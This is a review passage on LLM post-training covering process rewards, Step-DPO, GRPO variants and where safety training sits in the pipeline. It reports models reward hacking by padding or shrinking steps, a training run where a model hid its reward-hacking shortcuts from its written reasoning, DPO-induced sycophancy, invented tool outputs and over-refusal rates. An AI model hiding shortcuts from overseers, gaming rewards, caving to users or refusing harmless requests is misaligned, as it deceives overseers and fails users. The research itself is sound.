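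After training, using the PRM to choose the best of 256 solutions raised the step-trained Mistral model's accuracy from 84.1% to 89.1% on GSM8K and from 33.0% to 43.5% on MATH. The gain on MATH was more than twice the gain from PPO with step rewards, but this method multiplies the compute needed for every answer.

### Preference pairs that split at the first wrong step

Ordinary DPO compares whole solutions, so it lowers the probability of a rejected solution's correct steps along with the wrong ones, except where the chosen solution shares them. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, avoid this by moving the correct opening into the prompt. They sample solutions from the model, find the first wrong step in each failed one, and sample again from just before it until they get a correct continuation. With $s_{<k}$ for the correct steps before the error, $s_w$ for the better next step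 and $s_l$ for the wrong one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)$$

For the arithmetic slip, the prompt would be the question followed by the correct first step, "17 × 20 = 340". The chosen next step would be "17 × 4 = 68" and the rejected one "17 × 4 = 58". The loss excludes the tokens of the first step.

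Training on about 10,000 such pairs for fewer than 500 updates raised MATH accuracy by nearly three points for models with over 70 billion parameters. Pairs built from the model's own solutions worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4, which is consistent with the other evidence for on-policy data. Thomson's second DPO stage builds pairs in a similar way, but from decisions in a research session instead of steps in a calculation.

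Step-DPO needs a judge only to build the dataset. The model can't learn to exploit that judge during training, because the judge never scores its new outputs. But like any offline preference data, the pairs go out of date as the model changes.

### Step rewards in GRPO

In outcome-based GRPO, every token of a response has the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with step rewards. A PRM scores each step of each response in the group. The algorithm then normalises the scores across all the steps in the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards:

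$$\tilde{r}_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{R})}, \qquad \hat{A}_{i,k} = \sum_{j=k}^{K_i} \tilde{r}_{i,j}$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in response $i$, $\mathbf{R}$ is the set of all step scores in the group, $K_i$ is the number of steps in the response, and $\hat{A}_{i,k}$ is the advantage of every token in step $k$.

In a group of two solutions, one correct and one with the slip, the PRM scores a step 1 if the solution can still reach 408 from there and 0 otherwise. Four of the six scores are 1, so the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47.

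| Step | Score | Normalised | Step-level advantage | Outcome advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 1 |
| 17 × 4 = 68 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 1 | 0.71 | −2.12 | −1 |
| 17 × 4 = 58 | 0 | −1.41 | −2.83 | −1 |
| 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1 |

The step with the slip gets the largest penalty, twice that of the addition after it. But the correct first step of the failed solution also gets −2.12, because its advantage includes everything that went wrong later. The identical step in the other solution gets +2.12, which cancels the penalty in this group. If the two solutions had started with different steps, GRPO would have discouraged the failed solution's correct first step. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) is one of several later papers on directing the penalty at the error itself.

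*DeepSeekMath* reports that step rewards outperformed outcome rewards on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but shows this only in training curves. Both versions again used learned reward models. No outcome-reward version of the better-known 7-billion-parameter run has been published, so that run's gains can't be credited to step rewards.

Step rewards have a clearer advantage when every attempt at a problem fails, because step scores still separate an attempt with one slip from one that was wrong throughout. *SEVA* (2026) reports such a case for a model that checks whether sources support a claim. The SFT model's F1 score (combining precision and recall) was 64.9. The score was still below 65 after 350 steps of GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, but reached 69.0 after the same procedure with a process reward. The share of outputs in the required format also rose from 72% to 100%, which may account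 for part of the gain.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 had no process reward model

DeepSeek researchers had worked on both *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath*, but about a year later the company trained R1 without a PRM. The R1 paper lists three difficulties:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be too poor, and human labelling does not scale.
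- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking. Retraining it takes more computation and complicates the pipeline.

The paper reports that PRMs are good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation. It gives no figures for the failed attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, attributes the success of R1's outcome rewards to reliable answer checks in maths and code.

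R1-Zero's success shows that a model can learn long reasoning without step rewards, at least with a strong base model and a great deal of computation, though step rewards might still have helped. Judging steps seems to be a more serious problem for long reasoning than for the short solutions in *Math-Shepherd*. For example, a model may write 58, doubt it and correct it to 68. A PRM that penalises the 58 could teach the model to stop trying things out and checking them.

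The third and most general difficulty is the trade-off that *VeriGate* (2026) describes. Outcome rewards are sparse but hard to exploit if the checker is sound, while PRMs give denser feedback but can be biased and badly calibrated.

### Reward hacking by adding steps

Summing step scores creates an incentive to pad solutions, even if the PRM judges every step correctly. Suppose a correct solution adds three harmless lines, such as a restatement of the question, and each scores 1. In a GRPO group with this padded solution, the concise one and the one with the slip, the formula above gives the opening of the concise solution an advantage of 1.34 and that of the padded one 2.68. Training therefore reinforces the padded solution's opening twice as strongly, although both solutions are correct.

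The way of combining the scores decides how much padding pays:

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3 steps | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, with 3 filler steps | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Slip, 3 steps | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Slip, with 7 filler steps | 8 | 0.80 | 0 |

If the step scores are summed, a padded wrong solution scores higher than every correct one. Taking the mean removes the reward for padding a correct solution, but filler still reduces the effect of an error on the total score. Of the three methods, only taking the minimum gives a score that filler doesn't change.

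*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared summing step rewards with taking their minimum in reinforcement learning. Training with the sum collapsed almost from the start. With the minimum, a PRM-trained model matched one trained on verifiable rewards with about 30% as many training steps. The best model combined the PRM with verifiable rewards on a tenth of the data, so checking answers still helped.

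Scoring a solution by its lowest step score is less reliable for long solutions, because one wrongly rejected step gives the whole solution a low score. If a PRM wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, it rejects 14% of correct three-step solutions but 87% of correct 40-step ones. This could push a model towards shorter reasoning than the problem needs.

Other methods limit the influence of the step scores instead. An earlier method, used as a baseline in *Save the Good Prefix*, mixes the average step score with a reward for the correct final answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) tries several schemes. One divides each step's score by the number of steps, then weights the step-level advantage at 0.2 and a verdict on the whole solution at 0.8. With scores of +1 and −1, this scheme would reverse the incentive in the example. The step-level advantage at the opening would be 2.60 for the concise solution and 0.74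 for the padded one.

### PRIME: step rewards without step labels

PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), answers DeepSeek's objections more directly. It trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ only to predict whether whole solutions are correct, but writes that prediction in the same form as DPO's implicit score. Because the score is a log ratio, it splits into one reward per token:

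$$r_t = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)\big)$$

Here $c_t$ is the prompt together with all the tokens before $y_t$. Suppose the reference model gives "58" a probability of 0.5 after "17 × 4 =", and $\pi_\phi$ has learned from failed solutions to give it 0.1. At $\beta = 0.05$, the token's reward is −0.08. If the reference model gives "68" a probability of 0.4 and $\pi_\phi$ gives it 0.8, its reward is +0.03. A filler sentence has a reward of zero if both models give it the same probability.

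No one has to define or label reasoning steps. The implicit PRM also keeps learning from new solutions and their checked answers during reinforcement learning, so it can adapt when the policy starts to exploit it. Starting from an SFT checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome-only reinforcement learning in 40% of the training steps, and its final reward was 6.9% higher. This comparison is better evidence for step rewards than the *Math-Shepherd* table because its baseline did use checked answers. But PRIME also updates a second model throughout, so it reduces computation by less than it reduces training steps.

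### Step rewards with and without SFT first

In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used step rewards to train models to answer questions about medical images. They found that models whose reasoning went wrong early were more likely to answer incorrectly, so they designed MRPO, a variant of GRPO, to penalise early errors most.

During training, GPT-5-mini compares each sentence of the model's reasoning with a reference explanation and rates it valid or invalid. The reward for a response combines the similarity of its answer to the correct one, the share of valid sentences, and a penalty for too few or too many sentences. If the answer is wrong, MRPO changes the advantages within the response. Tokens in valid step $k$ of $K$ get $+|A|$, and tokens in an invalid step get

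$$-\exp\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{K-1}\right)|A|$$

where $A$ is the response's ordinary GRPO advantage. An invalid first step therefore gets 2.7 times the penalty of an invalid last step, and a valid opening gets a positive advantage, unlike in *DeepSeekMath*.

MRPO beat GRPO on all four models tested, by an average of 0.4 to 1.1 points over eight benchmarks. However, the GRPO baseline's reward also included the share of valid sentences, and the team had no run that rewarded only answers. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of directing the penalty at particular steps, not the benefit of process supervision.

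Even that benefit depended on the exact formula. Jung and colleagues tried five ways of penalising invalid steps on two models, and four of them scored below plain GRPO on both. One of the four subtracted a fixed amount for each failed step, and the model learned to avoid the penalty by writing only 1.4 steps on average. Padding is the opposite behaviour, but both are possible because the model can change its score by changing how many steps it writes.

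The quality of the judge mattered more than the formula, and training on poor step scores can leave a model worse than it was before. With Med-PRM, a medical PRM that receives the text but not the image, as the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average fell from 26.8 before training to 24.3 after MRPO. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it rose to 29.1.

The team also tested whether to run SFT on the reference explanations before reinforcement learning. The table separates the three datasets used in training from five new ones.

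| Training | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, familiar | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, new | Qwen3-VL 8B, familiar | Qwen3-VL 8B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 22.3 | 28.8 | 25.6 |
| SFT | 26.3 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 24.9 |
| GRPO | 29.1 | 24.2 | 29.1 | 28.5 |
| MRPO | 29.6 | 25.0 | 29.4 | 28.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 29.7 | 22.7 | 33.5 | 24.8 |
| SFT, then MRPO | 30.9 | 23.4 | 34.2 | 25.1 |

Running SFT first helped on familiar datasets and hurt on new ones. For the Qwen3 model, it raised MRPO's average by 4.8 points on familiar datasets and lowered it by 3.9 points on new ones. MRPO beat GRPO by 0.2 to 1.2 points whether or not SFT came first. The choice of starting checkpoint therefore mattered more than the redirected step penalties, and it did not make those penalties much more or less useful.

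### Whether its position in the chain matters

Each of these studies put process supervision at one point in the pipeline and compared it with leaving it out or replacing it. None varied its position relative to DPO or outcome-based reinforcement learning.

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to testing where a step-wise stage belongs. It trains on expert solutions one step at a time. Given a problem and part of a solution, the model generates unconstrained reasoning and then writes only the next step. The reward depends on how closely that step resembles the expert's. Running this stage before RLVR gave the best results, better than either alone. This shows that combining the two helps, but testing whether their order matters would also require running RLVR first.

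There is a reasonable case for putting process supervision early, because step feedback is most valuable while the model rarely reaches a correct answer, and a later stage with checked answers could remove habits the model picked up by exploiting a PRM. The order might matter less with DPO, since a Step-DPO stage has no live scorer to exploit. A developer could test the effect of order by training two copies of one SFT checkpoint with equal compute, giving one step-level training before RLVR and the other the same training after it.

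### Scoring what a model admits in its reasoning

A step score can also change what a model writes about its own behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of the shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

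Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes this run as small and contributing to no released model. The 61% refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared. Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

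Scoring steps for correctness penalises mistakes in the work rather than admissions of cheating. If a PRM rejects "17 × 4 = 58", the model can raise its score by doing the arithmetic correctly. But a model penalised for writing "I'll just hard-code the expected answer" can most easily avoid the penalty by omitting that sentence and hard-coding the answer anyway. The final answer still passes the checker, so nothing else in the reward discourages this.

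The distinction is less clear in practice. A judge rating the quality of each step may well mark down an admitted shortcut, and the model that shrank its reasoning to 1.4 steps also avoided penalties by leaving steps unwritten. Developers who want feedback on each step without pressuring the model to leave things out of its reasoning can score something other than the reasoning. *DeepTool* (2026), a method for models that use external tools, gives a reward for each step but computes it only from the action the model takes. The thinking before the action affects the reward only through its effect on the action.

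## What happens to safety training along the chain

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, to keep helping with harmless ones and to avoid misleading users. Developers often start it in SFT, and each later stage can weaken or strengthen what the model learned. They must also decide whether to do dedicated safety training early, late or throughout. Few researchers have tested the same safety stage at different points in the sequence, so most of the evidence comes from testing a model after each stage or from removing safety data from one stage at a time.

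### Safety scores by stage

Ai2 published safety averages for each stage of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The Tülu models became less safe in both later stages, and DPO caused more than three quarters of the loss. The failure rate roughly doubled, from 6.9% to 14.5% at 8B and from 5.6% to 11.7% at 70B, though the final safety scores still look high. Ai2's preference pairs may explain the decline. They relied on GPT-4o ratings that did not cover harmlessness, so a useful answer to a risky question could beat a refusal.

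Tülu's safety average covers six tests. Most of the prompts are harmful requests, some disguised by a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round safety training), and the model scores by refusing them. One of the six, XSTest, also measures over-refusal, because 250 of its 450 prompts are harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. A model that refused everything would get only 44% on XSTest but nearly full marks on the tests of harmful requests. The average therefore favours caution, and a small drop could partly mean that the model had stopped refusing harmless questions.

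Olmo 3's average safety score rose at every stage. Most of the gain came when Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning run, although the prompts for that run had no separate category for safety. Training on other tasks therefore doesn't always reduce safety, though the average doesn't show why the score rose.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 models, concludes that post-training and distillation may systematically degrade safety. That conclusion fits the Tülu results better than the Olmo results. The study also compared finished models from different developers, so it can't show which training stage caused any loss of safety.

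### How DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic

Safety averages like these can miss other bad behaviour, such as sycophantic agreement, where a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. In the running example, the model says that 17 × 24 is 408, the user insists this is wrong, and the model apologises and offers 398.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often models give in when their correct answers are challenged. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study first answered correctly, and challenged each answer with 11 different objections. Olmo 3 7B Instruct gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after RLVR.

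The DPO data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, both the chosen and rejected responses complied with the user, and the chosen one was simply better written.

The cause was the choice of teachers. In the delta-learning pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, and the larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. DPO teaches the student what distinguishes the two teachers, and that includes differences nobody intended to teach. In theory, the reward that best explains such pairs is

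$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected teachers give to a response. A behaviour equally common in both teachers earns nothing, while one that is 22.5 times as common in the chosen teacher earns 3.1. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers. The log of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

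Swapping the labels gives the most convincing evidence. The student's rate was 35% with the original delta-learning pairs alone and 0.6% when the small model's responses were the chosen ones. Swapping the labels is not a remedy, because it would also teach the student to prefer the small model's weaker answers. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that learn from preferred and dispreferred responses did at least as much harm as DPO.

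Filtering out up to 60,000 examples barely helped, because the signal is spread thinly over the dataset. Pairs chosen by a judge from many models' answers caused less than half of the increase. The official Tülu 3 8B model, which used only judged pairs, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, but its sycophancy rate more than doubled when the team retrained it on delta-learning pairs. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by changing teachers, but this may lower benchmark scores, since Ai2's best benchmark average for the Instruct model came from using both kinds of pair.

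RLVR probably left the habit unchanged because few of its prompts involve a user who disputes a correct answer, and a late stage is unlikely to remove a behaviour that it rarely samples.

### Habits from SFT that outlast later stages

SFT can also teach a model unwanted habits. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in the finished Tülu 3 model to separate chunks of its SFT data. Several examples taught the model to refuse to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the finished model refused many kinds of harmless questions about the phone. About 250 examples denied false claims, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned from these to deny true claims as well, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

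Murray and colleagues followed three other habits through the 8B model's SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints:

- giving very short answers in Malay and Indonesian
- writing code with no introduction when the prompt contains "Write a Python function"
- using a particular format for maths solutions when the question has an elaborate framing

Each habit grew stronger and weaker with no clear pattern, but none disappeared. A more harmful habit also survived. The SFT data had taught the model to solve some maths problems with a Python library that it could not run, so it invented the library's output. Adding LaTeX to the prompts made the model do this 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. RLVR on maths did not remove the habit, although many of the invented results were wrong and would have earned no reward.

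The team did not repeat the DPO and RLVR stages with different SFT data, so it can't say how those stages change such habits in general. It did reduce the false denials with simple changes to the SFT data, either removing the one-sided examples of denied inventions or adding examples that confirm true ones. For over-refusal of this kind, balancing the SFT data is more likely to work than relying on a later stage to correct it.

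### Safety before task reinforcement learning

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues for putting safety training in the middle of the chain. Verma's example is a web-browsing agent. SFT teaches it to write valid tool calls, DPO teaches it to respect its limits, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to complete tasks. Verma argues that if the agent did not learn the limits first, reinforcement learning would train it to abandon them for a slightly higher completion rate.

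The DPO data come from a checker that passes or fails each action. Each pair contrasts two actions taken from the same state of a web page, such as setting a priority field to "High", as the user asked, or to "Low". Like Step-DPO, this pairing avoids penalising the good actions in a failed session.

Verma reports no run with the stages in another order. The argument is also weak because, if reinforcement learning readily trades limits for completed tasks, it can do so after a DPO stage too. Even in the ideal case, the DPO preference reliably lasts only if the final stage keeps a KL penalty towards the DPO model. Verma's build plan checks for rising task success and stable entropy during reinforcement learning but tests safety and success together only afterwards, so an agent that had started to ignore its limits could pass the earlier check.

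Whether early safety training survives depends heavily on what follows it. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on maths or code. On average, reasoning SFT raised the rate of harmful responses by 25 percentage points, while RLVR lowered it by 3. The fairest comparison is between three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which already had safety training. The table gives each model's percentage of harmful responses on each test.

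| Test | Before | RLVR on maths | SFT (OpenThinker) | SFT (s1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (mixed harmful requests) | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 50.3 |
| Q-Harm (harmful questions) | 10 | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Physical safety | 16 | 14 | 35 | 29 |
| Hate speech | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| Controversial topics | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 30 |

RLVR clearly did less damage than SFT, but the claim that it maintains safety is too strong. On BeaverTails, by far the largest of the tests with 1,000 prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, almost four standard errors. The average across all the RLVR runs fell mainly because it includes a pretrained maths model that had little safety training to lose. That model gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts before RLVR and to 38.0% or 52.6% afterwards, depending on the run. The BeaverTails rate rose in all three RLVR runs that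 started from instruction-tuned models, by 0.6, 2.8 and 5.8 points.

Cho and colleagues also analyse the ideal case. Let $s$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and let $w = \exp(r/\beta)$ be the factor by which the reward multiplies a response's probability before rescaling. The change in the safety rate on a prompt is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}(w)}$$

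If the reward is unrelated to safety, the covariance is zero and the refusal rate stays the same. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time. A maths reward that never applies to the request leaves the rate at 90%. But if maths training teaches the model to always attempt an answer, and this habit carries over and multiplies the weight of complying by 4, refusals fall to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 4), or 69%. The formula does not predict how far habits carry over in a real network, so experiments are needed to measure it.

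### Safety after reasoning training

A developer can accept the loss and restore safety later. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Safety Tax* on s1.1-32B, the second SFT model in the table above. They ran SFT for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. Examples in DirectRefusal have a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain have long reasoning about each request.

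| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Average reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning SFT | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Then SFT on DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| Then SFT on SafeChain | 30.8 | 56.3 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. On another model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy on GPQA, a science test, by 8 points, while the rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

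The harm score also mixes mild offences with serious dangers. One of the paper's examples of a harmful question asks for the "f word" in Spanish.

All three reasoning models in the study had learned to reason through SFT, and the safety stage was also SFT, so the experiment does not test a safety stage that follows reasoning reinforcement learning. Two later papers suggest that much of the tax comes from how developers carry out the safety stage.

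Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. They tested this on s1.1-7B, which initially averaged 57.8 on reasoning and responded safely to an average of 38.3% of harmful prompts across three safety tests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe responses, original data | Safe responses, rewritten data |
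|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting preserved a great deal of reasoning ability and lowered safety by at most 3 points, though the model still lost between 9 and 16 points on reasoning. The smaller loss agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting.

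After training on R1-ACT, the model was safe on an average of 98.4% of prompts across those three tests, but a different classifier judged 40% of its answers to BeaverTails questions harmful. Xie and colleagues found that 10 examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. If that result holds, 1,000 examples and five passes may be far more than a late safety stage needs.

### Reinforcement learning as the late safety stage

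Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the late SFT with GRPO in *SAVeR²*. They ran SFT on 100 safety prompts, then GRPO on harmful requests and maths, coding and other reasoning problems. GPT-4o scored each response to a harmful request on four points: whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety, whether the response was free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the refusal offered useful alternatives.

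When the safety and reasoning updates conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety update. With $g_s$ and $g_r$ as the two gradients, it uses

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\, g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$, the safety update would partly undo the reasoning update. The formula changes $g_s$ to $(0, 2)$, which keeps only the part that doesn't oppose the reasoning update. This protects reasoning only on the problems in the current batch and only for small steps.

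On a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained by SFT on R1's outputs, the safety average rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for maths, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell by 6 points, so the claim that the method eliminates the safety tax is slightly overstated. Still, capabilities fell much less than in the SFT experiments. GRPO with a single safety score lowered the maths, coding and knowledge average by 3.8 points and reached a safety score of only 78.7.

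Over-refusal is a bigger problem, as the next table shows. Safety is the average score on two tests that use harmful requests, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | Safety | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 4.7 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 59.3 | 2.0 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 94.3 | 35.0 |
| SFT on RealSafe-R1 | 97.1 | 64.7 |
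| *SAVeR²*, no harmless prompts in training | 99.0 | 47.7 |
| *SAVeR²*, with harmless prompts | 96.1 | 22.3 |

The version with the safety average of 92.8 refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Training on harmless prompts that sound dangerous halved that refusal rate and lowered safety by 3 points, but the model still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as before the safety stage. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because these test sets deliberately use prompts that are likely to trigger them. A late safety stage still needs training prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, and developers should report over-refusal next to the safety score.

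Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason partly by reinforcement learning. The share of safe answers on one test rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share in which the reasoning also correctly identified the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing safety training after reasoning RL, though MMLU is a poor measure of R1's main strengths, maths and coding.

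The method also rewards what the model writes in its reasoning. In an accidental Google training run that Dragan and Popa describe, a penalty on written reasoning made the model less likely to mention its shortcuts. A model trained with this method could likewise learn to write a suitable safety assessment without basing its answer on it.

### Helpfulness first, then safety

Reasoning is not the only skill that safety training can interfere with. A model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, treat the balance as a constrained problem: make the model as helpful as possible, provided that its average safety score $g$ stays above a threshold. Their method, SACPO, first trains for helpfulness to get a policy $\pi_r$, then trains for safety with $\pi_r$ as the reference. The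 ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_r(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g(x,y)\right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight given to safety. Suppose the helpful model refuses a dangerous request 20% of the time, and $g$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The refusal rate rises to 65% with $\beta/\lambda = 0.5$ and to above 99.9% with $\beta/\lambda = 0.1$. In the ideal case, reversing the order of these two stages, or any two, would give the same result.

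Wachi and colleagues used DPO to train Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, for helpfulness and then safety, and also in the reverse order. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original's on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers kept the two sets separate because judges tended to rate safe answers to harmful prompts as helpful too. Training for helpfulness first made the model much safer, with a slight loss of helpfulness. This order also beat Safe RLHF, a more complex PPO method that trains for both goals at once.

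The reverse order usually gave comparable results, but there was a noticeable gap at $\beta/\lambda = 0.01$. The comparison is rough because the first stage used $\beta = 0.1$ when helpfulness came first and 0.01 when safety came first. With only 83 safety prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of around 5 points.

Bhandari and colleagues also used preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and found that the final model was more harmless when harmlessness was trained first. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that safety training should come last. The choice of method mattered more than the order in SACPO, where replacing DPO with a related method, KTO, in the safety stage gave much worse results.

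SACPO also describes a way to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety without another training run. A developer trains a helpful model, overtrains a copy of it for safety, and averages the weights of the two. This worked better than averaging a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained only for safety. The method suits a late safety stage because the developer can choose the mixture after testing for both over-refusal and harmful answers.

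### Safety rewards during PPO

Developers can also train for safety during the reinforcement learning stage. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes one method, from OpenAI. The team wrote simple statements about responses, such as that a response contains an apology or judges the user. A language model checks which statements are true of a response, and a small weighted formula turns the results into a score. PPO then maximises the sum of this score and the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

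The rules specify when to refuse and when to comply, so they can penalise both unnecessary refusals and unsafe answers. For example, a polite refusal would lose points if the user asked for 17 × 24 but gain points if the user asked how to build a bomb. The model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and avoiding over-refusal, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety feedback. The rules are also easier to update than a large set of human labels. But the experiment compared sources of reward within one stage, so it does not show where that stage belongs in the sequence.

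It also had no DPO stage. No lab appears to have published a recipe with a broad DPO stage followed by PPO aimed specifically at safety. The nearest examples each lack one part:

- **Llama 2** used PPO with a separate safety reward, but after rejection sampling.
- **Tülu 3** ran PPO after DPO, but for maths and checkable instructions.
- **Qwen2.5** followed DPO with online training that covered harmlessness among several other qualities, but used GRPO.

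The sequence is technically straightforward, and these recipes give no reason to think it would fail. Its effect on safety is simply unmeasured.

### Safety data in both SFT and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) trains for safety in two stages, SFT and then reinforcement learning. For the first stage, the team gives a reasoning model the relevant part of a written safety policy and has it reason about a prompt. A judge model filters the responses, and SFT trains the model on the good ones with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. During reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy but not to the model's reasoning scores the answers. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduces the pressure on the model to write reasoning just to raise its score. *Internalizing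 Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes SFT on safe reasoning followed by reinforcement learning with safety rewards as the common pattern for reasoning models.

OpenAI tested the contribution of each stage by removing its safety data.

| Safety data in SFT | Safety data in RL | Result on safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Worst, but with fewer over-refusals |
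| Yes | No | Intermediate |
| No | Yes | Intermediate |
| Yes | Yes | Best, but with more over-refusals |

The second row is the most direct evidence on whether early safety training lasts. The model learned the policy during SFT, then went through reinforcement learning without safety data, and was still safer than a model with no safety training. The third row shows that starting safety training late also works, but not as well as training in both stages.

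This is the best evidence for keeping safety data in training throughout, but the model with safety data in both stages also had more safety training in total. A fairer test would divide a fixed amount of safety data between the stages in different ways. It would also count over-refusals, since part of the gain from a second round of safety training may come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

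## Controlled experiments that change the order or the starting point

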